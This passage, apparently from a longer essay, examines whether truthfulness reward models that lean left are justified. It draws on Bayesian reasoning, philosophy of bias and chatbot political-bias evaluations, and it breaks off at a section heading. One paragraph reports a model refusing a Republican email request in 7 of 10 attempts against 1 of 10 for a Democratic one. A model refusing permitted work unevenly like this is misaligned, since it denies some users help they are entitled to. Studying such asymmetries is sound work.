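The death penalty is the topic that facts do least to settle. Research has not resolved whether executions deter murder, so a truthfulness reward should not strongly favour either side's claim about deterrence. Many supporters think murderers deserve to die, and would think so even if executions deterred nobody. Many opponents correctly point out that courts sometimes convict innocent people, but a supporter can accept this and still consider the punishment just. The truth-trained reward models leaned right on this topic. The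 evidence on deterrence does not justify that lean, and the right's errors about vaccines would not justify a left lean on the death penalty either.

Many policy sentences state a goal but make no specific prediction. One left-leaning sentence in TwinViews calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, while its right-leaning counterpart calls for less, to promote innovation and growth. A regulation can protect consumers and slow growth at the same time, so the factual assumptions behind both sentences could be true. Unless the regulation is specified, even complete knowledge of the facts would give no basis for a reward model to score one sentence above the other.

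The reply therefore justifies part of a skew in the scores for policy statements, where a statement includes or clearly depends on a premise that the evidence contradicts. Identifying these cases requires checking each premise, and an overall error rate for the left or the right is no substitute.

### A side's track record as evidence

There is also a statistical argument for a broader skew. If right-leaning claims are more often false, then a claim's political direction is evidence of whether it is true, and a reward model could use it much as an insurer uses a driver's age to estimate risk.

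Bayes' theorem shows how much the clue matters. Suppose again that 15% of the left's claims and 30% of the right's are false. Before checking, the odds that a claim is true are 85 to 15 for the left and 70 to 30 for the right. Suppose direct evidence, such as a set of budget accounts, is 20 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives about 113 to 1 for the left and 47 to 1 for the right, or probabilities of 99.1% and 97.9%. The evidence has reduced the gap between the two sides from 15 points to about one.

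| Direct evidence | Chance that a left-leaning claim is true | Chance that a right-leaning claim is true | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 70.0% | 15 |
| 3 to 1 in favour | 94.4% | 87.5% | 7 |
| 20 to 1 in favour | 99.1% | 97.9% | 1 |
| 20 to 1 against | 22.1% | 10.4% | 12 |
| 200 to 1 against | 2.8% | 1.2% | 2 |

The track record matters when there is little evidence or when the evidence conflicts with it. Evidence of 20 to 1 against a claim leaves a large gap between the probabilities of the two sides' claims because both started out likely to be true. Once the evidence is strong enough in either direction, the record barely affects what a reasonable person should believe.

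This does not carry over directly to reward scores. Under the Bradley-Terry training rule, differences in score correspond to odds. Suppose a reward model learned from pairs of one true and one false claim and made ideal use of political direction. A left-leaning claim would then start 0.89 points ahead, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' starting odds. Direct evidence favouring the truth of each claim by 20 to 1 would raise both scores by the same amount, so the lead would still be 0.89. If training used β = 1, two answers that were equally likely to be given beforehand would move to a split of about 71–29 in favour of the left-leaning one, even though both are almost certainly true. If developers used the probability of truth as the reward instead, the split would be about 50.3–49.7.

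A record that should barely affect anyone's beliefs could still substantially affect what a chatbot writes. Developers who wanted to allow the clue would need to stop it from influencing well-established claims.

Knowing a claim's political lean also improves the scores less than the twofold difference in error rates suggests. A reward model that cannot check any claims could give each one 0.775, the overall share of true claims in the example. Its average squared error, counting true claims as 1 and false ones as 0, would be 0.174. Giving left-leaning claims 0.85 and right-leaning ones 0.70 would lower the error to 0.169, an improvement of about 3%.

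### When the record is fair evidence

Track records are still useful in some cases. Dellsén argues in *Interthematic Polarization* that an error on one topic can be a good reason to distrust someone on an unrelated one, because false beliefs generally come from defective reasoning or misleading evidence, and either can affect more than one belief. For example, someone whose sources are misleading about the causes of climate change may well rely on the same sources about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Dellsén accepts that there are exceptions, since poor reasoning about a very difficult mathematical problem may be no guide to how well a person understands other people's behaviour.

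A record of false claims is a good reason to doubt a new claim when the record belongs to a particular source and the new claim is hard to check. An editor should be more suspicious of an unverified story from a site that has published forty hoaxes than of one from a careful news agency. The record of "the right" is much less informative because it combines very different sources. Törnberg and Chueri found that right-wing parties without populist rhetoric did not link to less factual sites, so the record of the radical right is poor evidence about a claim from a conventional conservative party.

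Dellsén is also writing about testimony, where we know who is making the claim. A reward model usually receives text without a speaker, so it would have to infer the speaker's political side from the wording and then use that to estimate whether the claim is true. "Violent crime fell last year" could come from either party, depending on who is in office, and crime statistics are a much better guide to its truth than the speaker's inferred politics.

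Another difficulty is that each side can make the same inference about the other. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people may trust their own party's sources because they infer that those sources are more likely to be right, not because they put loyalty before accuracy. That may be true, and it makes partisans look more reasonable. But Dellsén's version of the inference starts by assuming that one's own belief is true, so a Democrat and a Republican who both reason this way will each conclude that the other is less reliable. If a developer used the same reasoning, their politics would become part of the reward. The record needs to come from checks that people on both sides could accept.

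### A true claim in bad company

Judging a claim by the track record of the people who believe it can penalise a true claim. For example, mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 can, in rare cases, cause heart inflammation. Opponents of vaccination often repeat this alongside false claims. A reward model that had learned to associate their vocabulary with falsehood could give the true claim a low score, and a user asking about side effects would get a worse answer.

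*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* (Piovarchy 2023) discusses a similar problem for people. In one example, Jo thinks COVID-19 lockdowns will cost more lives through economic harm than the virus itself, but is uncomfortable that most people who oppose lockdowns are Trump supporters, whose other views she does not share. The philosophers Blanchard and Levy argue that this sort of agreement can be a reason to become less confident, but Piovarchy thinks it rarely is.

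Piovarchy's argument depends on the difference between being unreliable and anti-reliable. Someone who guesses coin tosses correctly half the time is unreliable, and their guesses are no use as evidence. An anti-reliable person, who always guesses wrong, would be extremely useful because we could bet the other way, but such people are very rare. If unreliable people's agreement counted against a belief, then every new believer we met at a convention on alien conspiracies should make us more certain that aliens do not exist, which is absurd.

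In the example with the 15% and 30% error rates, the right is not anti-reliable either, since 70% of its claims are true. If a political rumour of unknown origin has a 50% chance of being true, then learning that it belongs with the right's claims should raise that chance, though less than learning that it belongs with the left's. A reward model that treated right-leaning wording as a sign of falsehood would therefore count weaker evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

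Piovarchy also explains why Jo's worry can seem reasonable. To know that opposition to lockdowns is concentrated among Trump supporters, Jo must know that most other people, including many who are well informed, disagree with her. Their disagreement gives her a reason to doubt her view, and the Trump supporters' agreement gives her no further reason. A truthfulness reward should likewise lower a claim's score when epidemiologists have good evidence against it, whether or not the claim is popular at political rallies.

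### Whether one side could be right about everything

A penalty on right-leaning statements in general would be easier to defend if the right were wrong about most subjects. Joshi argues that partisans on either side should doubt that one side is wrong about so much.

The argument begins with a survey of 406 Americans on nine issues, including abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage. Political identity predicted answers on all nine, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.58. People who considered illegal immigration a serious problem also tended to oppose stricter gun control. Neither position implies the other, so something other than logic must explain why they go together.

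Joshi compares this with giving the public a difficult physics exam. The physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while everyone else's would be scattered. Political opinions, however, form two clusters. If one side is right about all the disputed issues, the other must be what Piovarchy calls anti-reliable. It must repeatedly choose the wrong answer on unrelated subjects, although guessing at yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right.

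A single mistake can cause many errors on related questions, as when an engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity makes one bad calculation after another. Joshi finds it hard to see what could mislead half the country about abortion, wages and policing at once, and concludes that committed partisans should be less confident.

This objection is strong against a penalty across all topics but weaker against the four-step argument, which requires only that one side make false claims at a higher rate. Joshi accepts that the objection puts little pressure on someone who thinks the other side is only slightly worse than chance.

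Partisans could reply that the other side makes mistakes because it distrusts experts who know better. Joshi answers that conservatives don't distrust experts in general. Their views on economic policy are often closer to economists' views than the left's are, and more liberals than conservatives take astrology seriously. The economic example has become less convincing since Republicans turned to tariffs. But distrust of experts still cannot explain disagreements over abortion or the death penalty, where experts can supply facts but cannot settle the moral question.

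Joshi considers a reply based on moral psychology more promising. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that liberals respond mainly to concerns about care and fairness, while conservatives also respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that the last three distort moral judgement and lead conservatives to wrong conclusions on many issues, while a conservative could say that they reveal moral truths that liberals miss. Either would have to defend a whole moral theory to support the claim.

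Dellsén's point about shared sources explains factual errors better. A broadcaster can mislead its audience about subjects as unrelated as vaccines, elections and the climate, so people who trust it could be wrong about many disputed facts without being generally drawn to falsehood. This fits the evidence that the supply of news explains part of the partisan gap. It gives us reason to expect a partisan difference in accuracy on the subjects the broadcaster misreports, but not to expect right-leaning statements to be wrong on every subject.

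In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden rejects Joshi's conclusion altogether and uses a simple model to show why. Each independent thinker in the model has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly. On three questions, the chance of getting all of them right is 21.6%, compared with 14.4% for any particular pattern with one mistake and 6.4% for getting all three wrong. The completely correct set of answers is therefore the most common one, even though most people make at least one mistake, and independent thinkers cluster around the truth.

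Other people in the model copy every opinion of a leader, who is also right 60% of the time. They form a second cluster, which is wrong on about 40% of questions, although nobody in it is anti-reliable. Hedden argues that belonging to a cluster should therefore make people more confident that they are right about everything. With ten questions, an individual has a 0.6% chance of getting them all right, while someone in the core of one of two clusters has about a 50% chance.

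Hedden's model is a reply to Joshi's claim that the side that is wrong more often must be anti-reliable, but it does not show which side that is. Where the two clusters disagree and there is no other evidence, each answer has about a 50% chance of being right. Hedden adds that neither major American party need be the cluster around the truth, and that direct evidence, such as studies of the minimum wage and employment, can show which answer is more likely to be right. Whether Joshi or Hedden is right, the existence of two political camps does not by itself justify a truthfulness reward that favours either.

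### Kelly's standard and three reward models

The last step of the argument infers that if a skew in the scores is accurate, it is also unbiased. Thomas Kelly's account of bias as a systematic departure from a standard helps test this inference, because it requires us to specify the standard. For a truthfulness reward, the standard is the evidence for each statement, so the reward is biased against the right if it systematically scores right-wing statements lower than the evidence for them warrants.

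Whether an error counts as bias can depend on the standard used to judge it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Kelly treats truth itself as a norm, so that someone who follows misleading evidence counts as biased. People once had good evidence that the sun went around the earth, and the reviewer thinks they were mistaken but not biased. A reward model might similarly overrate a false accusation because most of the news reports it learned from were wrong. The distinction between being mistaken and being biased matters for assigning blame, but a developer would want to correct the score in either case. Evidence available now is therefore a better standard for testing a reward than the training text.

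The three reward models below show why an average is not enough. They all score the same set of claims, in which 15% of the left's claims and 30% of the right's are false.

| Method | True, left | False, left | True, right | False, right | Left average | Right average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each claim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Uses only the claim's side | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
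| Checks each claim, then adds 0.15 for the right | 1 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The first two have the same skew. The first meets the standard on every claim, while the second's scores do not distinguish true claims from false ones, and some of the left's falsehoods score higher than the right's truths. The third has no skew, but it adds an unearned bonus to every claim from the right. Average scores, whether equal or unequal, therefore do not prove that a reward model is biased or that it is unbiased.

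Kelly separates biased processes from biased outcomes for the same reason. In an example from Public Discourse (2023), someone uses a bad method, drawing conclusions about the whole United States from a single city, but gets the right result because the city happens to be perfectly representative. Similarly, the second reward model's averages match the two sides' accuracy, but would stop matching as soon as either side became more or less accurate.

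Freeman, Johnson and Stroessner (2024), in *Accuracy in social judgment does not exclude the potential for bias*, make a similar point about how people judge one another. They reply to the claim that bias research shows only that people use information they have learned is probabilistically accurate. In their simulations and empirical work, even probabilistically accurate responses regularly came with bias. A reward model's scores could likewise be accurate on average while many individual scores were unfair.

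*Disentangling Political Bias from Epistemic Integrity in AI Systems* (Rozado and Tetlock, 2025) proposes a measure of political bias that captures part of this. The measure multiplies a model's preference for one side's viewpoints by one minus its "epistemic integrity", a score from 0 to 1 for fair weighing of evidence, factual accuracy and good forecasting. If integrity is perfect, the bias is zero however large the preference. This gives the right answer for the first reward model in the table and would count much of the second one's skew as bias. But the formula also gives zero whenever there is no preference, so it would miss the third model's bonus for the right if the preference score came from the averages.

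### A cause that does not justify the score

A real difference in accuracy could also cause a skew without justifying it. Johnson describes an imaginary program, MatGPT, that learns from records of which students had successful careers in mathematics. Most of the successful students were men, and the program rejects an applicant called Mary because she does not resemble them. The records may be perfectly accurate, and they explain the decision, but they do not justify it if Mary's own grades are exceptional.

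In Johnson's neutral sense, a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open, such as MatGPT's reliance on past students. Replying to Johnson and other critics in *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly (2025) argues that many typical cases of bias are not best understood this way. A reward model that marks down a thoroughly documented claim because it sounds right-wing would be one of those cases. The documents already settle whether the claim is true, so the model has no need to rely on the track record.

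In the simulation, a neutral rule for suspending Twitter users also produced unequal results, but each user's risk came from links that user had posted. Suspending someone because other Trump supporters had posted bad links would be a different policy, even if it suspended the same number of users on each side. A truthfulness reward is like the neutral rule when it lowers the scores of statements that are themselves false, but like the second policy when it lowers a statement's score because similar-sounding ones were false.

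If the skew in the Pythia models came from text debunking real errors, partisan error would explain it. But to justify a low score for a sentence about voter identification, one would still have to show that the sentence itself makes a false or poorly supported claim.

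## Tests that separate a warranted skew from a biased one

Scores on well-chosen statements can show whether a skew is warranted or biased, which average scores can't, because the two explanations predict different patterns. If the skew is warranted, particular claims score low because they are false. The gap between left and right should then disappear among claims with equally good evidence, and reverse where the left's claims are weaker.

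A skew from claim selection should change when developers draw a new set of training claims, and a skew from label bias should change when a different panel labels the same claims. A skew from an association learned in pretraining should remain after both changes. It should also affect statements that no evidence could show to be true or false, such as "murderers deserve to die".

### One experiment on reward models

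A single experiment could test these predictions. Researchers would collect political factual claims and have specialists and a politically balanced panel label them. From these claims they would build three training sets of the same size, on the same topics, with every label correct. In the first set, half of the true claims and half of the false ones favor each side. In the second, 80% of the false claims favor the right and 80% of the true ones favor the left. The third swaps left and right. The researchers would train several reward models on each set, using different base models and a new sample of claims each time.

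Every reward model would then score three groups of new statements. The first has equal numbers of true and false claims favouring each side, with similar evidence behind them. On energy, for example, the true claims could be that human activity is warming the planet, which suits the left, and that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, which suits the right. The false claims could be that volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people do, which suits the right, and that a nuclear power station can explode like an atomic bomb, which suits the left. The second group consists of value judgements written by committed people on each side. The third is a random sample of real claims, such as every factual claim from a randomly chosen week of congressional debate.

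| Test statements | Warranted skew | Claim selection | Learned association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real claims | The side with fewer false claims leads | The lead changes with the training set | The same side gains in every training set |
| Claims matched for truth | No lead | The lead changes with the training set | The same side leads in every training set |
| Value judgements | No lead | The lead probably changes with the training set | The same side leads in every training set |

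Several causes may contribute to the skew, so the researchers would need to estimate the size of each. Suppose that on the matched claims the left leads by 0.30 points after training on mostly right-wing falsehoods, and trails by 0.10 after training on mostly left-wing ones. The effect of selection is half the difference between these results, or 0.20. Averaging the results cancels out the two selections and leaves a lead of 0.10. If the balanced training set also gives a lead of about 0.10, a learned association is the likely cause.

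Now suppose that the reward models with balanced training give the left a lead of 0.34 on the random sample of real claims. Subtracting the 0.10 leaves 0.24. If false claims score 1.6 points lower than true ones, and the right's error rate in the sample is 15 percentage points higher, the warranted lead is 1.6 × 0.15 = 0.24, the same amount. In this invented case, about 70% of the skew would be warranted and the rest would be bias.

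The experiment also needs a control for the effect of training itself, because Kamal and colleagues found that even training on neutral text often shifts a model's political scores. The researchers could train another batch of reward models on the same claims with the true and false labels shuffled at random. Shuffled labels contain no information about truth or politics, so about half of these models should lean each way. The spread of their leads would show how large a skew can arise by chance.

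Comparing scores separately for true and false claims would also help. A reward model might recognise the volcano myth, which many articles debunk, but miss the one about nuclear explosions. Left-leaning claims would then score higher than right-leaning ones among the false claims but not among the true ones. This would suggest uneven knowledge rather than a general penalty on right-wing vocabulary, though the model would still fail to catch the left's errors.

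Matching the statements is the hard part because two true claims can differ in how well known they are, and a reward model may score the more familiar one higher for that reason alone. The experiment also needs many statements. If scores vary by about one point from statement to statement, 500 statements on each side give a 95% margin of error of about 0.12 points, too wide to detect a lead of 0.10. With 2,000 on each side, the margin is about 0.06. Writing that many value judgements is easy, but checking 4,000 factual claims would cost far more than training the reward models.

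Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Existing tests cover parts of it, mostly on chatbots' answers.

### Preference and epistemic integrity

David Rozado studies political bias in AI systems, and Philip Tetlock is a psychologist known for research on forecasting. Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, the funding page for their project, gives more detail on the two parts of their bias measure. Viewpoint preference (VP) is how much more favourably a model describes one side's people, institutions and opinions, whether or not the facts support the difference. Epistemic integrity (EI), the score for handling evidence, also covers understanding of other perspectives. In symbols, ideological bias (IB) is:

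$$IB = VP \times (1 - EI)$$

Rozado and Tetlock propose measuring integrity with turnabout tests, questions about facts and future events, and tests of whether a model can present each side's arguments without caricature. Forecasts are especially useful because nobody knows the right answer when the model answers. A partisan labeller cannot mislabel next year's inflation figure, although whoever writes the questions still chooses which events to ask about.

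A model with a VP of 0.4 and an EI of 0.9 has an ideological bias of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. One with a VP of 0.1 and an EI of 0.5 has a bias of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The first model favours one side four times as strongly but counts as slightly less biased because it handles evidence much better. That seems right in principle, since a careful model may favour one side because the evidence does. But the ranking is fragile. If the first model's EI were 0.87, its bias would be 0.052 and the order would reverse. EI combines several very different skills, so a change of 0.03 could easily come from how the researchers weight them.

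A single integrity score can also hide errors that all fall on one side. Suppose two models each answer 100 factual questions, 50 where the truth suits the left and 50 where it suits the right, and each gets ten wrong. The first misses five of each kind, while the second makes all its mistakes where the truth suits the right. Both are 90% accurate, so if they have the same viewpoint preference, the formula gives them the same bias. But the second model is 100% accurate when the truth suits the left and only 80% accurate when it suits the right.

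Reporting integrity separately for each side would expose this. Rozado and Tetlock recommend treating preference and integrity as two coordinates instead of relying only on their product, but a single integrity coordinate still doesn't show whether integrity differs between the two sides.

### Turnabout tests on thirty models

In a 2026 Manifund update, Rozado reported turnabout tests on thirty language models. The team submitted a paper on the results, "Beyond Viewpoint Affinity", to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

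In one set of experiments, models judged material that had little to do with politics, such as mathematical proofs, computer code, paintings and CVs, and researchers changed only the political identity of the person behind it. This is a clean test because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. On average, models were modestly more favourable when the person was on the left, and the asymmetry shrank as models became more capable.

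The other family used politically framed evidence, including research designs, news articles, protesters' behaviour and data on whether policies worked. The political cue came from the source, the groups involved or the side the result favoured. The left-leaning asymmetry was larger here, and more capable models did not show a comparable improvement.

How much of this larger asymmetry is bias depends on the task. Like Ruth and Omar with their study of the death penalty, a language model with well-founded beliefs about a policy has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts them. We should not expect more capable models to drop such beliefs, so well-founded beliefs would explain the lack of improvement about as well as a stubborn association would. This defence is much weaker when the task is to read a trend from a series of numbers. A breakdown by task would therefore be more informative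 than the average.

The team also tried centrist prompts, prompts that stressed rigour, more reasoning effort, and instructions to ignore irrelevant political cues. Each reduced the asymmetry only partially. The next step is to give some of the tasks to people. The matched-information experiments found that people on the left and right were about equally biased. If the models consistently leaned left, they would therefore differ from a politically mixed group of people, even if they were no more biased than a typical person.

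Researchers could apply the same method to reward models. They would show a reward model two versions of a study that differ only in which party the result favours, each followed by the sentence "The sample is large enough to support this conclusion". A truthfulness reward should give that sentence the same score both times, because the result does not affect the size of the sample.

### The Washington Post test and its replication

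Turnabout tests are less familiar to the public than simpler tests that count chatbots' left-leaning answers to political questions. The best-known recent example of the simpler kind is in The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The newspaper asked several models political questions and told them to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

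OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

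Schaul had each model answer every question five times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable. The result was therefore not a fluke of one answer, but all the repeats used the same instructions. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

A later replication first used the original prompt and got results similar to the newspaper's. It then removed the word limit, and then the rest of the prompt. Finally, it dropped "fringe" questions, keeping only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

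| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Replication without the prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The first drop is unsurprising because a 30-word answer has little room for a second side. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level, perhaps because people often write essays to argue for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

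Dropping the fringe questions is defensible, since one of them asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and most conservatives would say no. But dropping them greatly changes the result. The percentages correspond to 51 one-sided answers out of 150 before the filter and 15 out of 95 after it, so the filter removed 36 of the 51.

Some lean remained despite the lower figures. Two newer models regraded the remaining answers by a stricter standard, which counted any preference for the left's arguments even when the answer also presented the right's. By that standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's leaned left at least slightly. Most of the lean was mild, and only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly on the left. The figure for GPT-5.5 could be almost anywhere between 10% and 80%, depending on the instructions, the questions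 and the definition of a lean.

None of these figures measures how much of the lean is warranted. If a chatbot argues only against tariffs, the test scores the answer as left-leaning whether it is reporting economists' evidence on prices or ignoring a reasonable national security argument for them.

### Slant as users perceive it

The newspaper took its questions from research by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University, who had ordinary people judge the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics.

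*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the perceived slant of Google's. They rated xAI's models as the second most slanted, although the company advertises unbiased answers.

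The Democrats' judgements are the most persuasive part of this evidence, because partisan bias should make them reluctant to accuse a chatbot of favouring their own party. But a perceived slant need not be an error. For example, the statement that humans are warming the planet sounds left-leaning to many Americans, but it is true.

The researchers reply that most of their topics involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve. This is a good reply for questions like the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer that abolishing it "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people perceived that answer as left-leaning. The reply is less complete for topics such as school vouchers, where studies of pupils' results bear on the choice. Hall accepts that what users consider neutral may not be correct, and planned to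 repeat the test on questions with clear factual answers.

People's ratings can also disagree with other measures. Users' ratings of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. A year later, The Washington Post found DeepSeek's model almost as one-sided as OpenAI's. The two tests used models of different ages and answers of different lengths, so it is unclear whether the models' politics changed or only the way they were measured.

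A short instruction to take a neutral stance made the answers seem less slanted, and users trusted them more. Hall says in Schaul's article that people preferred neutral answers even over ones that matched their own party. Training a reward model on this preference would probably make a chatbot's answers about the death penalty more balanced. It might also make the chatbot sound uncertain about vaccines, because the preference is for a neutral tone rather than accuracy.

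### Paired prompts

AI companies mostly compare how a model handles opposite requests instead. Each pair of prompts in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks for the same kind of help on the same topic from two political perspectives, such as an essay arguing for Democratic health care policies and one arguing for Republican ones. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

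Anthropic tested models on 1,350 prompt pairs covering 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used its own model to grade the responses, including those from its own models, but it also tried GPT-5 as a grader, and GPT-5's grades matched those of Anthropic's model on 92% of pairs. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

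The graders agreed closely overall but differed somewhat in what they counted as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader checks the answers for faults such as personal opinions, one-sided coverage and language that amplifies the user's anger. OpenAI's models showed little bias on calm questions and a moderate amount on emotional ones. Strongly worded liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. This could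 be because the models agree more readily with liberals, or because the liberal prompts were more provocative. Matching the prompts for emotional force would be one way to find out.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is more informative. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the share of ChatGPT's responses is similar, OpenAI's estimate means that fewer than about one political response in 575 shows signs of bias. The Washington Post's test of a later OpenAI model put the share of one-sided responses at 80%. The two figures are based on different questions and definitions, and neither is much use unless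 these are reported with it.

Most results on the newest models come from developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than its predecessor. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for three of its models in October. The AI-run site also tested two Claude models on 36 mirrored prompt pairs of its own, and graders from other companies rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed for each model. Thirty-six pairs are too few to distinguish 99% from 90%.

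The same site reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused a Republican request to write an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts, and a Democratic one in 1 of 10. If the true refusal rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. Since the site tried several prompts, one such result could still be luck.

Direct endorsements seem to be rare. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The structure of the answers differed significantly depending on whether the chatbot's memory of the user was on. Most other tests leave out this personalisation, so their results may not match what regular users see.

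### Training for consistency

A developer can also turn paired prompts into a training signal. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) first describe a bias that a test of opinions would miss. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of the religion's harms. When they asked the same of Islam, it refused a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations instead. This difference can matter even if neither answer contains a false sentence, so a reward for truth alone might not detect it.

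Phan and colleagues compare a model's answers across 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They measure sentiment consistency, which is how similar the two answers are in tone and framing, and helpfulness consistency, which is how directly the model follows the prompts. They report both because a model could score well on sentiment consistency by hedging about everything, or on helpfulness consistency by writing propaganda for anyone who asks.

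Their training method uses a similar combination. An AI writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic to serve as anchors. A judge then places the model's own answer on a scale from 1, close to the left anchor, to 5, close to the right one. For the prompts that train balance, the reward is:

$$\text{reward} = \text{balance} \times \text{helpfulness}$$

Balance is highest at 3, the midpoint. An answer that avoids the question might score 1 for balance but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A useful but slanted answer might get 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, while one that is both useful and balanced gets 1. Multiplying the scores therefore makes evasion a poor strategy, whereas adding them would not. On a second set of prompts, the reward depends on helpfulness alone.

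| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |

Training on about 1,000 prompts was enough for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to score higher than every leading model in the comparison. The final test used a different judge model from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that Qwen merely learned one judge's scoring patterns. Qwen's score on Anthropic's paired prompts, which use different wording, also rose from 82% to 98%.

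GPT-5.5 scored 90% on those same prompts, but 38.0% for sentiment consistency. It evidently helps both sides about equally often but in a different tone, and a single score for "political bias" would not show this.

Training can also reduce even-handedness. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get good behaviour from a model despite flawed training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political texts that an AI had written from progressive and conservative viewpoints. The model's even-handedness fell from 82.0% to 49.8%, so including slanted texts from both sides was evidently not enough to keep it even-handed. When they labelled each text with its viewpoint during training and asked for an "unbiased" answer in the test, the score was 64.8%, so the labels prevented nearly half of the drop.

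### Even treatment and truth

A chatbot can get a perfect score for even-handedness even when one side is wrong. Suppose it writes two equally detailed and persuasive essays, one arguing that the MMR vaccine causes autism and one arguing that it does not. The first essay is wrong, so a truthfulness reward should score it much lower than the second, but a paired-prompt test would count that difference as a failure. Anthropic avoids some of this conflict by listing factual accuracy as a separate aim and asking for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, though someone still has to decide which topics lack that consensus.

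Consistency training has the same difficulty at the midpoint of its scale. The midpoint between "widespread fraud decided the 2020 election" and "it did not" is "it might have," which the evidence does not support. Phan and colleagues say that their method leaves consensus positions in place, but the reward has no term for accuracy, so the method does so only if settled questions are kept out of the training topics. They also acknowledge that the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance if the anchors are lopsided. If someone writes a moderate anchor for the left and an extreme one for the right, the midpoint will be too far to the right.

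Turnabout tests are better suited to factual claims because they keep the evidence the same and change only which political side it favors. Paired prompts change the position, and the evidence usually changes with it. One of Phan and colleagues' pairs sets gun control against Second Amendment rights. The strongest essay for gun control might rely on studies of suicide, and the strongest for gun rights on constitutional history. If a reward measured just truth, the two essays would get equal scores only by coincidence.

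## What developers and governments can ask of a truthfulness reward

A developer who finds that a truthfulness reward favours left-leaning statements can keep the skew, remove it from policy statements only, rebalance the training claims between left and right, or adjust the scores until the two sides' averages match. Each option rests on a different assumption about which side errs more, and US federal rules affect some of these options.

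### Keeping some or all of the skew

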